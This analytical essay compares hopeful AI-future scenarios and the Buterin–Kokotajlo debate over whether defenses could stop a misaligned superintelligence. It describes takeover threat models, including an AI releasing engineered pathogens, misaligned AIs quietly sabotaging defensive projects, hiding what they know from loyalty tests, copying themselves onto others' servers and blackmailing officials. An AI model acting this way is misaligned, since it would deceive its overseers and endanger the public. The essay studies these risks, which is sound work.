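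In the Tool AI pathway, people prevent dangerous AI more directly, by not building it. Foresight Institute asks what would happen if people chose "to scale tools, not agents". A system that designs vaccines on request could do much of what people want from human-level AI without having plans of its own.

If one laboratory limits itself to tools, its rivals can sell agents to its customers. The limit works only if nearly every capable developer observes it, which requires either a law that covers them all or an unusual lack of temptation to break it. The scenario therefore starts with a decision about the whole industry, even though the rest of it contains no dramatic vote.

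Petrini and Erkers report that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. Denkenberger found this surprising, because in a survey he ran on the Effective Altruism Forum only one of 39 votes was for banning AI agents. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because his question implied a permanent ban, while Erkers replied that her interviewees mostly regarded Tool AI as temporary. They liked it because it kept options open, so that society could get used to tools first and develop human-level AI later, when it was better prepared.

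That is a sensible reason for liking it, but the decisive choice is still ahead in 2035. Someone will have to judge that society is ready, and everyone else will have to wait for that judgment. A company that disagrees will have the same reason to move first as it had in 2025, and its chips will have had ten more years of development.

Petrini and Erkers treat the two pathways as complementary. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode on the project, *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), presents both as alternatives to a race toward human-level AI and discusses how to combine them. The combination is attractive because a limit on agents would allow the years needed to install d/acc's defenses. Developers could also use narrow tools to build those defenses.

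Limits on agents conflict seriously with d/acc, however. A short program can turn a language model into a simple agent by sending each answer back to the model as the basis for its next step and letting it use a browser or run code. Anyone who has downloaded a capable open-weight model can write such a program, so limiting agents requires somebody to control who gets the models or to watch what people run on their computers. Supporters of d/acc want to spread the models and protect people from being watched. A combined pathway would have to choose, perhaps by spreading narrow tools freely and restricting the most general models. That compromise is respectable, but it leaves the most powerful models with a few holders.

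In the Tool AI pathway, national and regional funds would also hold shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. Denkenberger thinks this is very important, because people who no longer earn wages could keep some influence as owners of capital. How much influence they keep depends on who votes the shares. If a fund's managers do, a citizen receives a yearly dividend but has about as much say over the robot company as a pensioner has over the firms in a pension fund.

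### Balance as a premise

The Future of Life Institute held a worldbuilding contest in 2022, with prizes totaling $100,000. Entrants had to describe the world of 2045 with a timeline, two short stories about daily life, and answers to a list of questions. The rules fixed much of the outcome in advance. They stipulated that human-level AI had existed for at least five years and that the United States, the European Union and China had kept up a steady but uneasy balance of power. They also ruled out any major war or other global catastrophe and required that the future look bright.

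Entrants had to explain how the world reached a happy ending. An entry in which the balance collapsed would have broken the rules, so a winning entry is not evidence that a balance would last. The entries can show which explanations thoughtful people choose when a happy ending is required.

*Peace Through Prophecy*, a prizewinning entry by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, explains its outcome by better government. The story begins in 2024 with a Chinese campaign to have local officials automate paperwork with AI. The campaign unexpectedly sets off an international competition to improve institutions, in which prediction markets play a large part. Governments that make better decisions come to recognize the danger of misaligned AI. The great powers then sign a treaty, the Delhi Accords, and make research on controlling AI their highest priority.

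The early part of this story has little drama. Provincial offices automate their paperwork, and governments copy their neighbors' good ideas for their own reasons, without trying to save the world. But a more competent government isn't necessarily a more cooperative one. A leader with better forecasts might learn that a treaty would save everyone, or that her country would win the race by eight months. Better institutions make a treaty more likely, but the world's safety in this story still depends on governments signing one.

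*Advanced AI possible futures*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, avoids committing to one outcome by varying its assumptions across five scenarios, which have ten endings in total. The scenarios differ in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralized or decentralized. Separating these two questions is useful because people who picture many AI developers often also assume slow progress without noticing.

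In one gradual scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, businesses take years to fit AI into complicated work because they have to customize it, review its security and train their staff. Investors see less transformation than they were promised, and private money for enormous new training centers dries up. Followers could then stay close mainly because the leaders slow down. That would make balance easier, but checks would have little to do with it. So far this slowdown has not happened, and spending on AI data centers has kept rising since the Centre stopped updating the scenarios in April 2025.

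The Centre also concludes that openness requires resilience. If many people can obtain powerful AI, some will misuse it, so a society that allows wide access has to be able to absorb the misuse. Buterin gives a similar reason for combining decentralization with defense.

Some hopeful writers state outright that they assume slow progress. *AI in 2035*, an essay about a humane future, describes its method as changing a few assumptions and playing them out realistically over 10–15 years, with a pinch of hope. The first assumption is that there will be no fundamental leap toward human-level AI, so readers who doubt it can judge how much of the rest to believe. The d/acc pathway would be easier to judge if it also stated how fast it assumes AI will progress, because replacing batteries, farms and career paths takes about a decade, and a one-year takeoff could begin and end partway through that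 work.

### Rivals under pressure, and a plan that needs a deal

The AI Futures Project's scenario of competing superhuman AIs is less hopeful than these, but it puts the checks under more strain. It shows rival AIs inspecting each other instead of only stating the principle, and it describes each step, so readers can disagree with any of them.

One event in it is relevant to the hope that people will learn from small failures: an AI program kills people at a hospital, and the deaths help to shift opinion. But a reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's page argued that people forget terror attacks fairly quickly, that an AI would have to kill about 10,000 people by accident to shift opinion, and that even then the government would probably choose the wrong policy.

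His figure is a guess, but the problem is real. A hopeful scenario needs accidents that are large enough to change policy, small enough to survive, and early enough to help. Learning from failure keeps people safe only if the system they study still resembles the one they build next. Air crash investigators usually aim to finish in about a year. If an AI investigation took that long and capability doubled every year, the systems in use by the end would be twice as capable as the one that failed. If capability doubled every month, they would be about 4,000 times as capable.

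Plan A, the AI Futures Project's hopeful text, takes the opposite approach to the d/acc pathway. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (July 2026) calls it a wish list, in contrast to the forecast in *AI 2027*. The plan starts on a similar timeline, with AI advancing fast and events heading for a bad end, then describes the best response Kokotajlo and his team could think of. It centers on a deal between governments. The verified slowdown that Axios described suggests what such a deal would involve.

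Plan A openly relies on a decisive choice to keep many actors. The leaders of rival states have to agree while AI development can still be slowed. An obvious objection is that this gives a few politicians even more power, when many people already fear concentrated power. The plan's prospects also depend on very few people. By the time Kokotajlo discussed it on a Lawfare podcast in early August, he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it.

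One advantage of the d/acc pathway over Plan A is that decentralized defenses help even when only partly adopted. If a third of towns install backup power, those towns are safer. Plan A is useful mostly as a whole, since a treaty that limits two great powers may be worth very little if a third power stays out. However, Plan A addresses the case in which AI advances quickly, where the d/acc pathway has much less to offer.

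| | d/acc pathway | *Peace Through Prophecy* | Competing AIs | Plan A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who acts | Communities, companies, scientists | Governments that learn to decide better | Rival companies, their AIs, the American government | Rival governments |
| What stops a dangerous AI | Local supplies and defenses limit the harm | The Delhi Accords and safety research | Inspection by rival AIs, then a bargain | An agreed slowdown |
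| Who pays for defense | Customers, through services that also protect them | Taxpayers | Humanity, by giving up most of space | Presumably the governments that sign |
| What happens when a check fails | Rich communities hold out longer than poor ones | The contest's rules exclude a catastrophe | Companies merge and misaligned AIs keep a share of power | Presumably the race resumes |
| Whether a date decides the outcome | Changes add up until 2035, if AI is slow enough | The signing of the treaty is crucial | A few months of very fast progress are crucial | The deal has to come in time |

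The Centre for Future Generations has no column because its scenarios vary the very conditions that the others hold fixed.

### Exploring is not predicting

Petrini and Erkers can defend their pathways without showing that the pathways are likely. Foresight Institute describes them as "tools for exploring possibilities" and for testing ideas, and they don't prescribe one preferred future. Climate researchers also use scenarios to see how a plan would do under different conditions, and the Centre for Future Generations cites that climate work as a model for its own. For example, a city can usefully ask how its flood wall would do with one meter of sea level rise without first deciding how likely that rise is.

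The answer is fair about probability, but it doesn't address the objection that a check wouldn't work even if people built it. The city's exercise is useful because somebody calculates whether the water would come over the wall. A scenario that describes a check without testing it against the threat hasn't explored much, however modest its claims. The d/acc pathway comes closest to a real test where it states who would be left in the dark, and it is weakest where an intelligent opponent would respond.

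Foresight Institute tried to make parts of the pathways checkable. It worked with the forecasting website Metaculus on questions about milestones in each future, which people can answer until 2030, and offered $5,000 for the eight best sets of comments. These forecasts can show whether the world is moving toward the scenario, but not whether the scenario's defenses would hold, because a country might reach every target for local batteries and still run them all on software with the same flaw.

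Kokotajlo's preferred method, which he described to Lawfare as scenario scrutiny, is better suited to that. It involves writing out in detail what would happen if people adopted a policy, and looking for the point where the story stops making sense. His team ran tabletop exercises for *AI 2027*, in which players made the decisions of companies and governments. Petrini and Erkers worked from interviews and written feedback. An exercise for the d/acc pathway could give one group of players the open-weight models of 2031 and a reason to attack. Other groups could play a rich town, a poor town and the company that sells both towns their grid software. The organizers would then record who still has electricity a week later.

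## Buterin's reply to AI 2027 and its authors' answer

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Buterin examined how nearly everyone dies in the scenario's race ending. A day later, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong and answered it passage by passage. Several other people who study AI risk joined the discussion.

Buterin disputes the last step of the AI 2027 scenario, in which Consensus-1, the AI that supposedly enforces the peace treaty between America and China, wipes out humanity in 2030. He expects superhuman AI later than 2027 and thinks his arguments get stronger the later it comes, but he mostly doesn't argue about the date or about whether superintelligent AI is dangerous by default.

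Buterin objects that the scenario is inconsistent. Consensus-1 gains almost godlike powers within a few years while everyone else's defenses hardly change, even though the same world has cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

That only helps if the second-strongest AI works for people. Kokotajlo sees no contradiction, because he imagines that during 2028 the leading AIs and their companies buy up, partner with or crush their competitors. The cures arrive, but OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs develop nearly all of them. He admits that the published race ending doesn't describe this. So Buterin found a real gap in the story, which Kokotajlo filled with a claim about corporate power. Most of their other disagreements depend on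 whether that claim is right.

### What the disease arithmetic requires

In the race ending, Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading pathogens in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones then kill the survivors.

Buterin proposes three defenses against this. He guesses that ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps could cut transmission by a factor of 4. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected could cut it by a factor of 3 if those people then quarantine, and boosting the immune defenses of the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He concludes that no existing airborne disease, not even measles, could then spread.

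A disease's reproduction number is how many people each case infects, on average, when nobody has any protection. Estimates for measles usually run from 12 to 18. If the number is 15, an eighteenfold cut would bring it down to 0.83, which is below 1, so an outbreak would shrink. A tenfold cut, the low end of Buterin's range, would bring it down to only 1.5, and measles would keep spreading.

The calculation also assumes that everyone has all the defenses. Suppose instead that a share c of transmission happens where all three work, and the rest happens where none do. A reproduction number of R then falls to R(1 − c + c/18), and an outbreak shrinks only if

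c > (18/17)(1 − 1/R).

| Share of transmission protected | Combined reduction | Disease that starts at 3 | Disease that starts at 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.9-fold | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| 71% | 3-fold | 0.99 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 6.7-fold | 0.45 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 15-fold | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.17 | 0.83 |

This is an illustration built on Buterin's guesses, not an estimate of what would happen. It suggests that adoption matters at least as much as how good the filters are. Defenders could leave more than a quarter of transmission unprotected and still stop a disease about as contagious as early Covid, but leaving 2% unprotected is too much to stop something like measles. An AI designing its own pathogen would have good reason to make it closer to measles.

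Assuming that the gaps all coincide is pessimistic. If each defense reached a random 90% of transmission, independently of the others, the combined reduction would be about 11-fold instead of 6.7-fold, because few places would lack all three. A disease with a starting reproduction number of 15 would still spread, but the number would fall to 1.4. In practice the gaps probably coincide, since a school that can't afford filters is likely to be in a town that can't afford rapid tests. The inequality that Petrini and Erkers worry about in their d/acc pathway would then put rich towns at risk too.

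The threefold cut from testing depends on a test that can detect the disease. Without one, the combined reduction falls to sixfold, and a disease with a reproduction number of 15 still spreads at 2.5 even with everyone protected. Standard PCR tests only find the genetic sequences they are designed to detect, so Buterin wants devices that read unfamiliar viral material directly from the environment. He argues that with enough of them, no pathogen could spread worldwide undetected.

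A reproduction number below 1 doesn't protect the people whom the attacker infects directly. At 0.83, each of them leads to about six cases, including their own. If Consensus-1 directly infected 10 million people, about 60 million would catch the disease. That would be one of the worst disasters in history, but fewer than 1% of people would be infected.

This fits Buterin's fairly modest claim. He thinks an AI is unlikely to win a clean victory in a war fought with AI-designed diseases, though such a war would be extremely dangerous and far from a clean victory for humans. He also admits that these defenses don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might not recognize).

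### Hacking and persuasion

Buterin thinks software security favors defenders in the long run, though many security experts think attackers will always find a way in. If only the attacker has a superintelligent tool for finding flaws, it will find plenty, but once everyone has one, developers can run it before releasing a program and fix the flaws it finds. He expects some flaws to survive, because it's hard to specify what people want a program to do, and because companies will use cheap programming to add features rather than make existing ones safer. But he doesn't think either reason applies to code that people's lives depend on.

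Buterin's evidence is a chart of falling error rates per thousand lines of code, which he drew from a survey by an AI research tool. The chart is weak support because an attacker may need only one flaw. At one flaw per 10,000 lines, a system with 10 million lines has a thousand flaws, and a tenfold improvement still leaves a hundred. For a critical program of 10,000 lines, the same improvement reduces the expected number from one to a tenth. So the argument depends less on the trend than on keeping critical code small and isolated, which he also recommends. He wants verifiable chips too, because secure software is of little use on tampered hardware.

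In *AI 2027*, 100 million superintelligent AI copies think at 2,400 times human speed. Buterin argues that if they can't write secure code, superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario assumes. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on Kokotajlo's post that the copies could write it, but the best AIs in this scenario all belong to one coalition. If some defense stood in their way, they could fail to produce it or produce a bad version.

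Persuasion raises the same problem. Buterin fears that an AI could convince people that they don't need defenses, or that anyone building them is a criminal. He hopes that online discussion will become more fragmented, so that no one can dominate it, and that each person will have an AI that runs on their own device and acts in their interest. A superintelligent persuader would then have to convince people who are each helped by a slightly less capable AI. An early example of such a personal defense is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans on the user's phone for suspicious links and rumors. Buterin concedes that universal adoption is unlikely within a few years, but thinks it might be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and some programmers, many of whom already consult several AIs.

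Kokotajlo asks where the loyal AI would come from. In the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. DeepCent might have an AI that could compete with OpenBrain's, but it is misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese adviser. His colleague Eli Lifland thinks it matters more whether people in 2028 can test an AI's loyalty than whether they can build a loyal one. AIs that had worked out such a test would have to keep people from discovering it, perhaps for a long time. He thinks this could seriously constrain AIs that are only somewhat smarter than humans.

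Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for two decades, doubts that people would build the defenses even when they could. If defensive AI stays ahead of harmful AI, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots, and why did nobody build it beforehand? This is one example, and a fairly mild harm compared with an engineered plague, but it counts against the assumption that a defense will exist just because somebody could build it.

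### Three conditions and one supplier

Buterin says his defenses depend on three conditions, especially if they are to save more than a few hobbyists. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all of them at once. And it must not dominate public discussion so completely that nobody bothers with defense.

Buterin spends most of his effort on the second and third, which pessimists tend to treat as lost causes, but the first may be the hardest. On that one, he thinks governments could either all lazily depend on a company such as Palantir or combine local and open-source technology. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the LessWrong discussion, doubts that independent police forces would help much against a national military run by AI. He suggests that the military itself could run different units on different companies'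 systems. That would spread the risk only if the systems didn't collude, and Finnveden and Davidson disagree about whether misaligned AIs would be more likely to make deals with one another or with people.

All three conditions become harder to meet if one group of AIs supplies most of the world's technology. Buterin expects a world able to cure aging to also have a wearable device that makes and injects treatments as soon as its wearer is exposed to a new infection. Kokotajlo agrees that an aligned superintelligence would build one. But if all the superintelligences are misaligned, only they could develop the device, and they would sabotage it if that suited their plans.

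Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubted that they could do this unnoticed. OpenBrain's employees don't want to die, so they could ask their AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and have human experts write a separate list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, OpenBrain would suspect the AI of holding back and could train it to stop.

Kokotajlo answered that outside experts could list the ten best ways for OpenAI to keep power from concentrating in its own hands, and that OpenAI is quite plausibly doing none of them. Yet people haven't agreed that this proves bad intent, because a company can always have ordinary reasons for its priorities. A misaligned AI could similarly draw attention to its defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. Finnveden replied that a company's whole staff has more power over its AI than a few nonprofits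 have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this for the case where everyone at OpenBrain wants the defenses and distrusts the AI, but he had imagined leaders who trusted the AI and a few worried junior employees. Davidson thought OpenBrain probably wouldn't make the effort.

Davidson's test takes few resources, and a company could start using it now. It would be most likely to work early on, while human experts can still think of things the AI should have thought of and before managers have come to rely on the AI's advice.

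### Six months against several years

Kokotajlo grants that a rival company with a friendly AI could probably foil any particular attack, including a biological one, if it prepared carefully. But he doubts that such a rival would be close enough behind the leader. If takeoff is as fast as in *AI 2027*, he thinks a six-month lead is probably too large for the rival to overcome, because the stronger AI could find a method the weaker one hadn't considered or sabotage its countermeasures.

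He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout the takeoff. But at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects the work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back more than three months. The company most able to help would then fall out of the leading group. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a close race, though his estimate is a guess and nobody knows how long the delay would be.

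Davidson replied that a six-month lead matters less if attackers and defenders both need years to install physical infrastructure. If each side needs three years, a follower six months behind will be five-sixths finished when the leader is done. He thinks this should make people happier about a world in which only one laboratory solves alignment, and warier of merging all the laboratories into a single project.

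People who make physical products tend to agree about the delays. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), the programmer and hardware entrepreneur George Hotz points out that a cheap shipment from China spends three weeks on a boat and that making a chip takes three months, however clever the software is. He isn't neutral, since he doesn't believe in a fast takeoff at all, but anyone who has waited for a part will recognize these delays.

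But such delays don't affect both sides equally. To stop a disease like measles, defenders have to prevent about 99% of transmission, which requires installing defenses in nearly every crowded building on Earth. The attacking AI needs a laboratory and a dozen places to release the pathogens, so slow supply chains favor it in that one attack.

Taking over the world requires more than releasing a plague. An AI that killed everyone too early would have nobody to run its power stations or make its chips, so it has to build robots and factories first. In *AI 2027*, it has a great many of them by 2030. Defenders can also use the years this building takes. Davidson's argument therefore works better for a whole takeover than for a plague, but it still requires defenders to start installing defenses before they have proof of an attack.

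### Surviving the first strike

Buterin thinks defenses can be worth having even if they don't guarantee survival. He argues that a likelihood of even partial failure would strongly discourage an AI that already held a powerful position from attacking. The same logic made cooperation easier in the repeated game, where promises lasted longer when attacks were rarely final.

How well defenses deter the AI depends on how much it would lose if an attack failed. Suppose the AI values complete control at 100 and expects a value of 60 from staying peaceful. If a failed attack leaves it with 0, it will attack only when its chance of success is above 60%, so defenses that keep the chance at 50% will deter it. If a failed attack leaves it with 50, it will attack whenever its chance is above 20%.

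Kokotajlo agrees that countermeasures could prevent a single decisive blow, but says they wouldn't necessarily stop Consensus-1 from winning the war. Even if France had a power grid that no superintelligence could hack, it would still have to defeat an enormous army of robots and drones built in the United States and China. With that army, the AI could keep fighting if a plague failed. It could also delay its attack and weaken people's defenses while they still trusted it. Deterrence therefore requires armies and industry that the AI doesn't control, as well as filters and secure computers.

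He accepted that reality would probably be messier than his scenario. His team had kept the ending simple partly to save words, and he could imagine a drawn-out war instead of one clean strike. But he thought that by the time a deceptive superintelligence had the trust of its company and the American government, it would be more skilled than its opponents and in a stronger position.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical of Buterin in *AI #125*. He argues that an attacker can pick whichever method the defenders have neglected, and that surviving a plague doesn't help if the AI later boils the oceans for its own purposes. He adds that even in Buterin's good outcome, AIs tell people what to think. The first objection is strong. The last isn't quite fair to Buterin, who wants each person's AI to answer only to that person, though Mowshowitz may be right that people would end up deferring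 to their AIs.

### Armor and police

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree less about policy than about the AI 2027 scenario. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin still wants to slow superintelligence down. He thinks its arrival would be safer in ten years than in three, and safer still in thirty. He thinks the least intrusive way to slow it is probably a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and that some of the technology that protects computers from hackers would also help inspectors verify such a treaty. He also supports alignment research and rules that make AI laboratories more transparent.

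Buterin disagrees with many safety advocates about who should have AI. If defense fails mainly when one actor gets far ahead, then opposing open-source AI is dangerous, and so is urging American laboratories to beat China. He favors publicly funded AI for the same reason. But he doesn't think publishing a model justifies advancing the frontier faster.

Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin about open source, and he shares Buterin's worry about building a single dominant AI and trusting it to be good. The only point he thought he might reject was Buterin's view that defense should "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. Buterin argues that hunting down every wolf requires worldwide surveillance by a dominant power, and that a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack.

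Kokotajlo would also choose armor where it works. But he points out that society deals with murder mostly by catching murderers, because it can't make everyone impossible to kill. He thinks superintelligence is similar. The world may be able to tolerate some misaligned weaker AIs, but not if the strongest are misaligned. In a short reply on X, which thezvi reproduces, he called d/acc valuable but argued that money and effort do more good when spent on preventing anyone from building a misaligned superintelligence before the world has aligned ones.

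Police can catch murderers after the crime because the state is much stronger than any murderer, but nobody could arrest a superintelligence that had already become stronger than the state. It would have to be stopped during development, which means controlling who may train what. Kokotajlo wants countries to do this together, and he says the result would be a single dominant power only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. Noah Weinberger, a commenter who has studied political science, replied that the Council's five permanent members can each veto whatever they dislike, so a binding worldwide treaty is a long way off. A deal between the United States and China wouldn't need the Council, but either side could also refuse it.

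### The challenge

Kokotajlo ended by challenging Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*. It would have one page on defensive projects that start now and quietly gather momentum, and one page on where events begin to differ from the original. Another one to three pages would cover the period up to about 2035 and explain why misaligned AIs still can't take over after winning over corporate and political leaders, or why they never win those leaders over.

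He predicted that Buterin would get stuck. For example, Buterin might write that loyal AI advisers help officials resist Consensus-1, and then have to explain who built the advisers. Nobody can build them until 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AIs may be working against anyone who tries.

The challenge was fair, because Buterin had complained that *AI 2027* left out what everybody else was doing. He doesn't seem to have written the scenario. Kokotajlo later made the same request of Davidson.

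One LessWrong reader did try, in a version that follows AI 2027's race ending until early 2028, when a household robot kills its owner. The news forces OpenBrain to recall its robots, and Congress starts to require safety tests. A struggling rival, working with a drug company, then secretly uses its AI to create a virus, hoping to hurt OpenBrain and profit from the cure. The pandemic becomes so bad that in 2029 a new American president takes control of OpenBrain's models, and China agrees to pause AI development in exchange for drugs and vaccines.

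A commenter found the opening somewhat plausible but thought the story stopped making sense in early 2028. The commenter argued that a misaligned AI wouldn't do harm for its own sake, and that one that wanted power would have every reason to make its robots safe, since a killing would only bring restrictions. The author answered that hackers or a robot's own engineers might corrupt it, which is possible but makes the turning point depend on luck.

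His story also does little to support Buterin's case. Open-source developers produce effective tools against misbehaving AI in 2026, but the tools play no further part. Instead, a scandal and then a treaty save people. One amateur attempt can't show that nobody could write a better one, but this one goes wrong roughly where Kokotajlo expected, at the step where defenses have to hold against the AI.

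### Buterin's answer a year later

Buterin returned to the argument in July 2026, when Kokotajlo's team published its Plan A. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out the plan, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In his response on X, which thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes at length, Buterin is noticeably less sure than in his 2025 essay.

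Buterin thinks the plan's supporters and critics are assuming different futures. He would side with the critics, who see the plan as a threat to freedom, if he were confident that AI would remain an ordinary technology. If he were confident that superintelligence was coming by 2030, he would be closer to Kokotajlo's team, whose plan he calls naive, though in that case "every other option is naive squared". He has no idea which future to expect, and he supports d/acc largely because secure software, protection against pandemics and reliable food supplies are worth having in both.

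That is a good reason to fund d/acc, but it's a weaker claim than the one he made in 2025, that such defenses could stop a superintelligence from winning. Mowshowitz agrees that the projects are good but says they won't be enough in a world with superintelligence.

The two sides have also moved closer on who should have the power to stop AI development. Plan A requires openness about research, which Buterin welcomes, and includes a threat to destroy computing capacity if the deal breaks down. As Buterin reads it, any one of two to five actors could set off a worldwide shortage of computing power, but none could cut off its enemies' supply and keep its own. His own proposal for a soft pause has the same feature. Plan A, in turn, includes spending a small part of its new wealth on defensive acceleration.

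To decide when to slow down, Buterin suggests that both camps agree on a list of triggers now. His examples are super-pandemics, unemployment above 25%, and something involving killer drones. Both camps could sign, since the worriers expect these events and the skeptics don't. If enough of them happened within a set period, everyone would become more open to a pause.

Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but asks who would make the agreement and who would honor it, since people have already passed many supposed red lines with little thought. The choice of triggers is also a problem, because unemployment and pandemics are effects on society that may come well after the change in AI that causes them. A jump in unemployment could be a useful warning if takeoff lasted ten years, but in *AI 2027* it lasts about nine months, and a company could go from superhuman programmers to superintelligence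 before most employers had decided whom to lay off.

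## The critics' case that attack may outrun defense

Kokotajlo's objections to Buterin mostly assume that one group of misaligned AIs supplies the world's technology. A more general argument, which doesn't depend on that assumption, is that some future invention might make mass destruction so easy that no realistic amount of defense could keep up. Bostrom analyzed this possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), four years before Buterin's first essay on d/acc.

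Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are moderately harmful or do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck.

### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make a bomb.

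Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. The government could have closed physics departments, but the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. After explosions in a few cities, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

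Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from preparing a terrible crime. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people have a wide range of motives, so a few of them would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

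Defensive accelerationism would leave the first two features largely in place, because Buterin opposes both mass surveillance and a dominant world authority. If the hypothesis is true, some of the freedoms he wants to protect help make the world vulnerable. Bostrom also doubts that differential technological development, his own idea, would be enough. Developing protective technology first helps only for a while if protection remains much harder than destruction. He suspects this may be true of nuclear weapons.

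A balance between great powers could fail in a different way, which Bostrom calls a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise attack, partly because neither could find all of the other's missile submarines. If someone had invented an easy way to track them, whichever side fired first would have survived fairly well, so each would have had a reason to fire first even if the two were equally strong.

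### One attacker in a million

The threat of punishment deters most criminals, but not those who are willing to die. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual". In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If each of them could destroy a city, civilization would not survive, even if the police caught them all afterward.

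Reducing the number of attackers would help little. Bostrom doesn't know whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so he treats each power of ten in that range as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by only 0.3 powers of ten. If the range spans four powers of ten, halving changes the outcome in about 7.5% of cases, which fits his estimate of 5–10%.

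How many failures defenders can tolerate depends on how much harm a single attack does. Bostrom imagines a weapon that takes five moderately skilled people a year to make. If it is a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions from one release, civilization would probably fall within a few years, because only one team has to succeed. A police force that stopped 95% of bombers would have done well. But if the authorities had a 95% chance of stopping each of 20 teams making the pathogen, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one got through.

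The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in a blog post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Hanson hasn't seen anyone produce data showing that guns, germs, planes and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, though many people warn of this trend. He also worries about basing policy on very unlikely extremes, since lawyers have long said that bad cases make bad law. His demand for data is fair when someone claims the danger is already growing. It is weaker against Bostrom, because a black ball would be a sudden discovery, and a graph of deaths drawn in 1932 would have shown no sign of nuclear weapons. But Bostrom's urn metaphor includes no estimate of how likely a black ball is, so it can't settle how much freedom people should give up to avoid one.

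### Rules that bind only the defender

Even an attacker and a defender with equally good AI may not be free to do the same things. otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, point out that a company or government that runs a defensive AI has to obey the law. A hostile AI can copy itself onto other people's servers, pay helpers with stolen money and blackmail officials. (They wrote about half of the essay with help from AI, which some readers disliked, but the legal argument doesn't depend on who drafted it.)

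The critics compare the defensive AI to existing institutions. Suppose a hostile AI prepares an attack from servers in a country whose government regards it as a harmless business. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but has few rights outside them, so it couldn't touch the servers. The police have wider powers, but only within their own country and only after someone breaks a law. An army could act abroad, but it would have to violate a border over a crime that hasn't happened yet, which might start a war. Some owners might also want their AI to take over, so defenders couldn't count on permission to switch it off.

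Lawful defenders have advantages over criminals, who have to hide. They can raise money openly, hire thousands of people, warn the public and ask internet companies for help. Governments could also pass laws that let defenders act sooner. But otto.barten and Martin note that such laws could threaten citizens, and an AI allowed to break into computers on suspicion is close to what people wanted protection from.

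*Michael Thiessen's Shortform* argues that an AI guarding his home couldn't just wait for attacks, because another AI might cut off its electricity or destroy its processor with a laser. To be safe, it would have to watch and control far more of the world than the home, and perhaps all of it. This claim is too strong for ordinary life, where people protect their homes without owning the power station. A battery would deal with the power cut, but a clever opponent would then choose a different attack. If Thiessen is right about such opponents, nobody could have complete defense without controlling nearly everything, so two neighbors couldn't both have it.

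### A hundred software flaws

These arguments treat the attacker's advantage as roughly fixed. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the advantage can shift to the defender as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half of a border is nearly useless because an army can go around it, but extending it along the whole border only doubles the cost and makes it far more than twice as effective.

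They apply the same idea to the Normandy landings of 1944. By a longstanding military rule, attackers need about three times the defenders' strength at the point where they break through. The Allies misled Germany about where they would land, so Germany had to spread its troops along the coast. If both sides had had many more soldiers, Germany could have guarded every plausible beach better, and surprise would have helped the Allies less.

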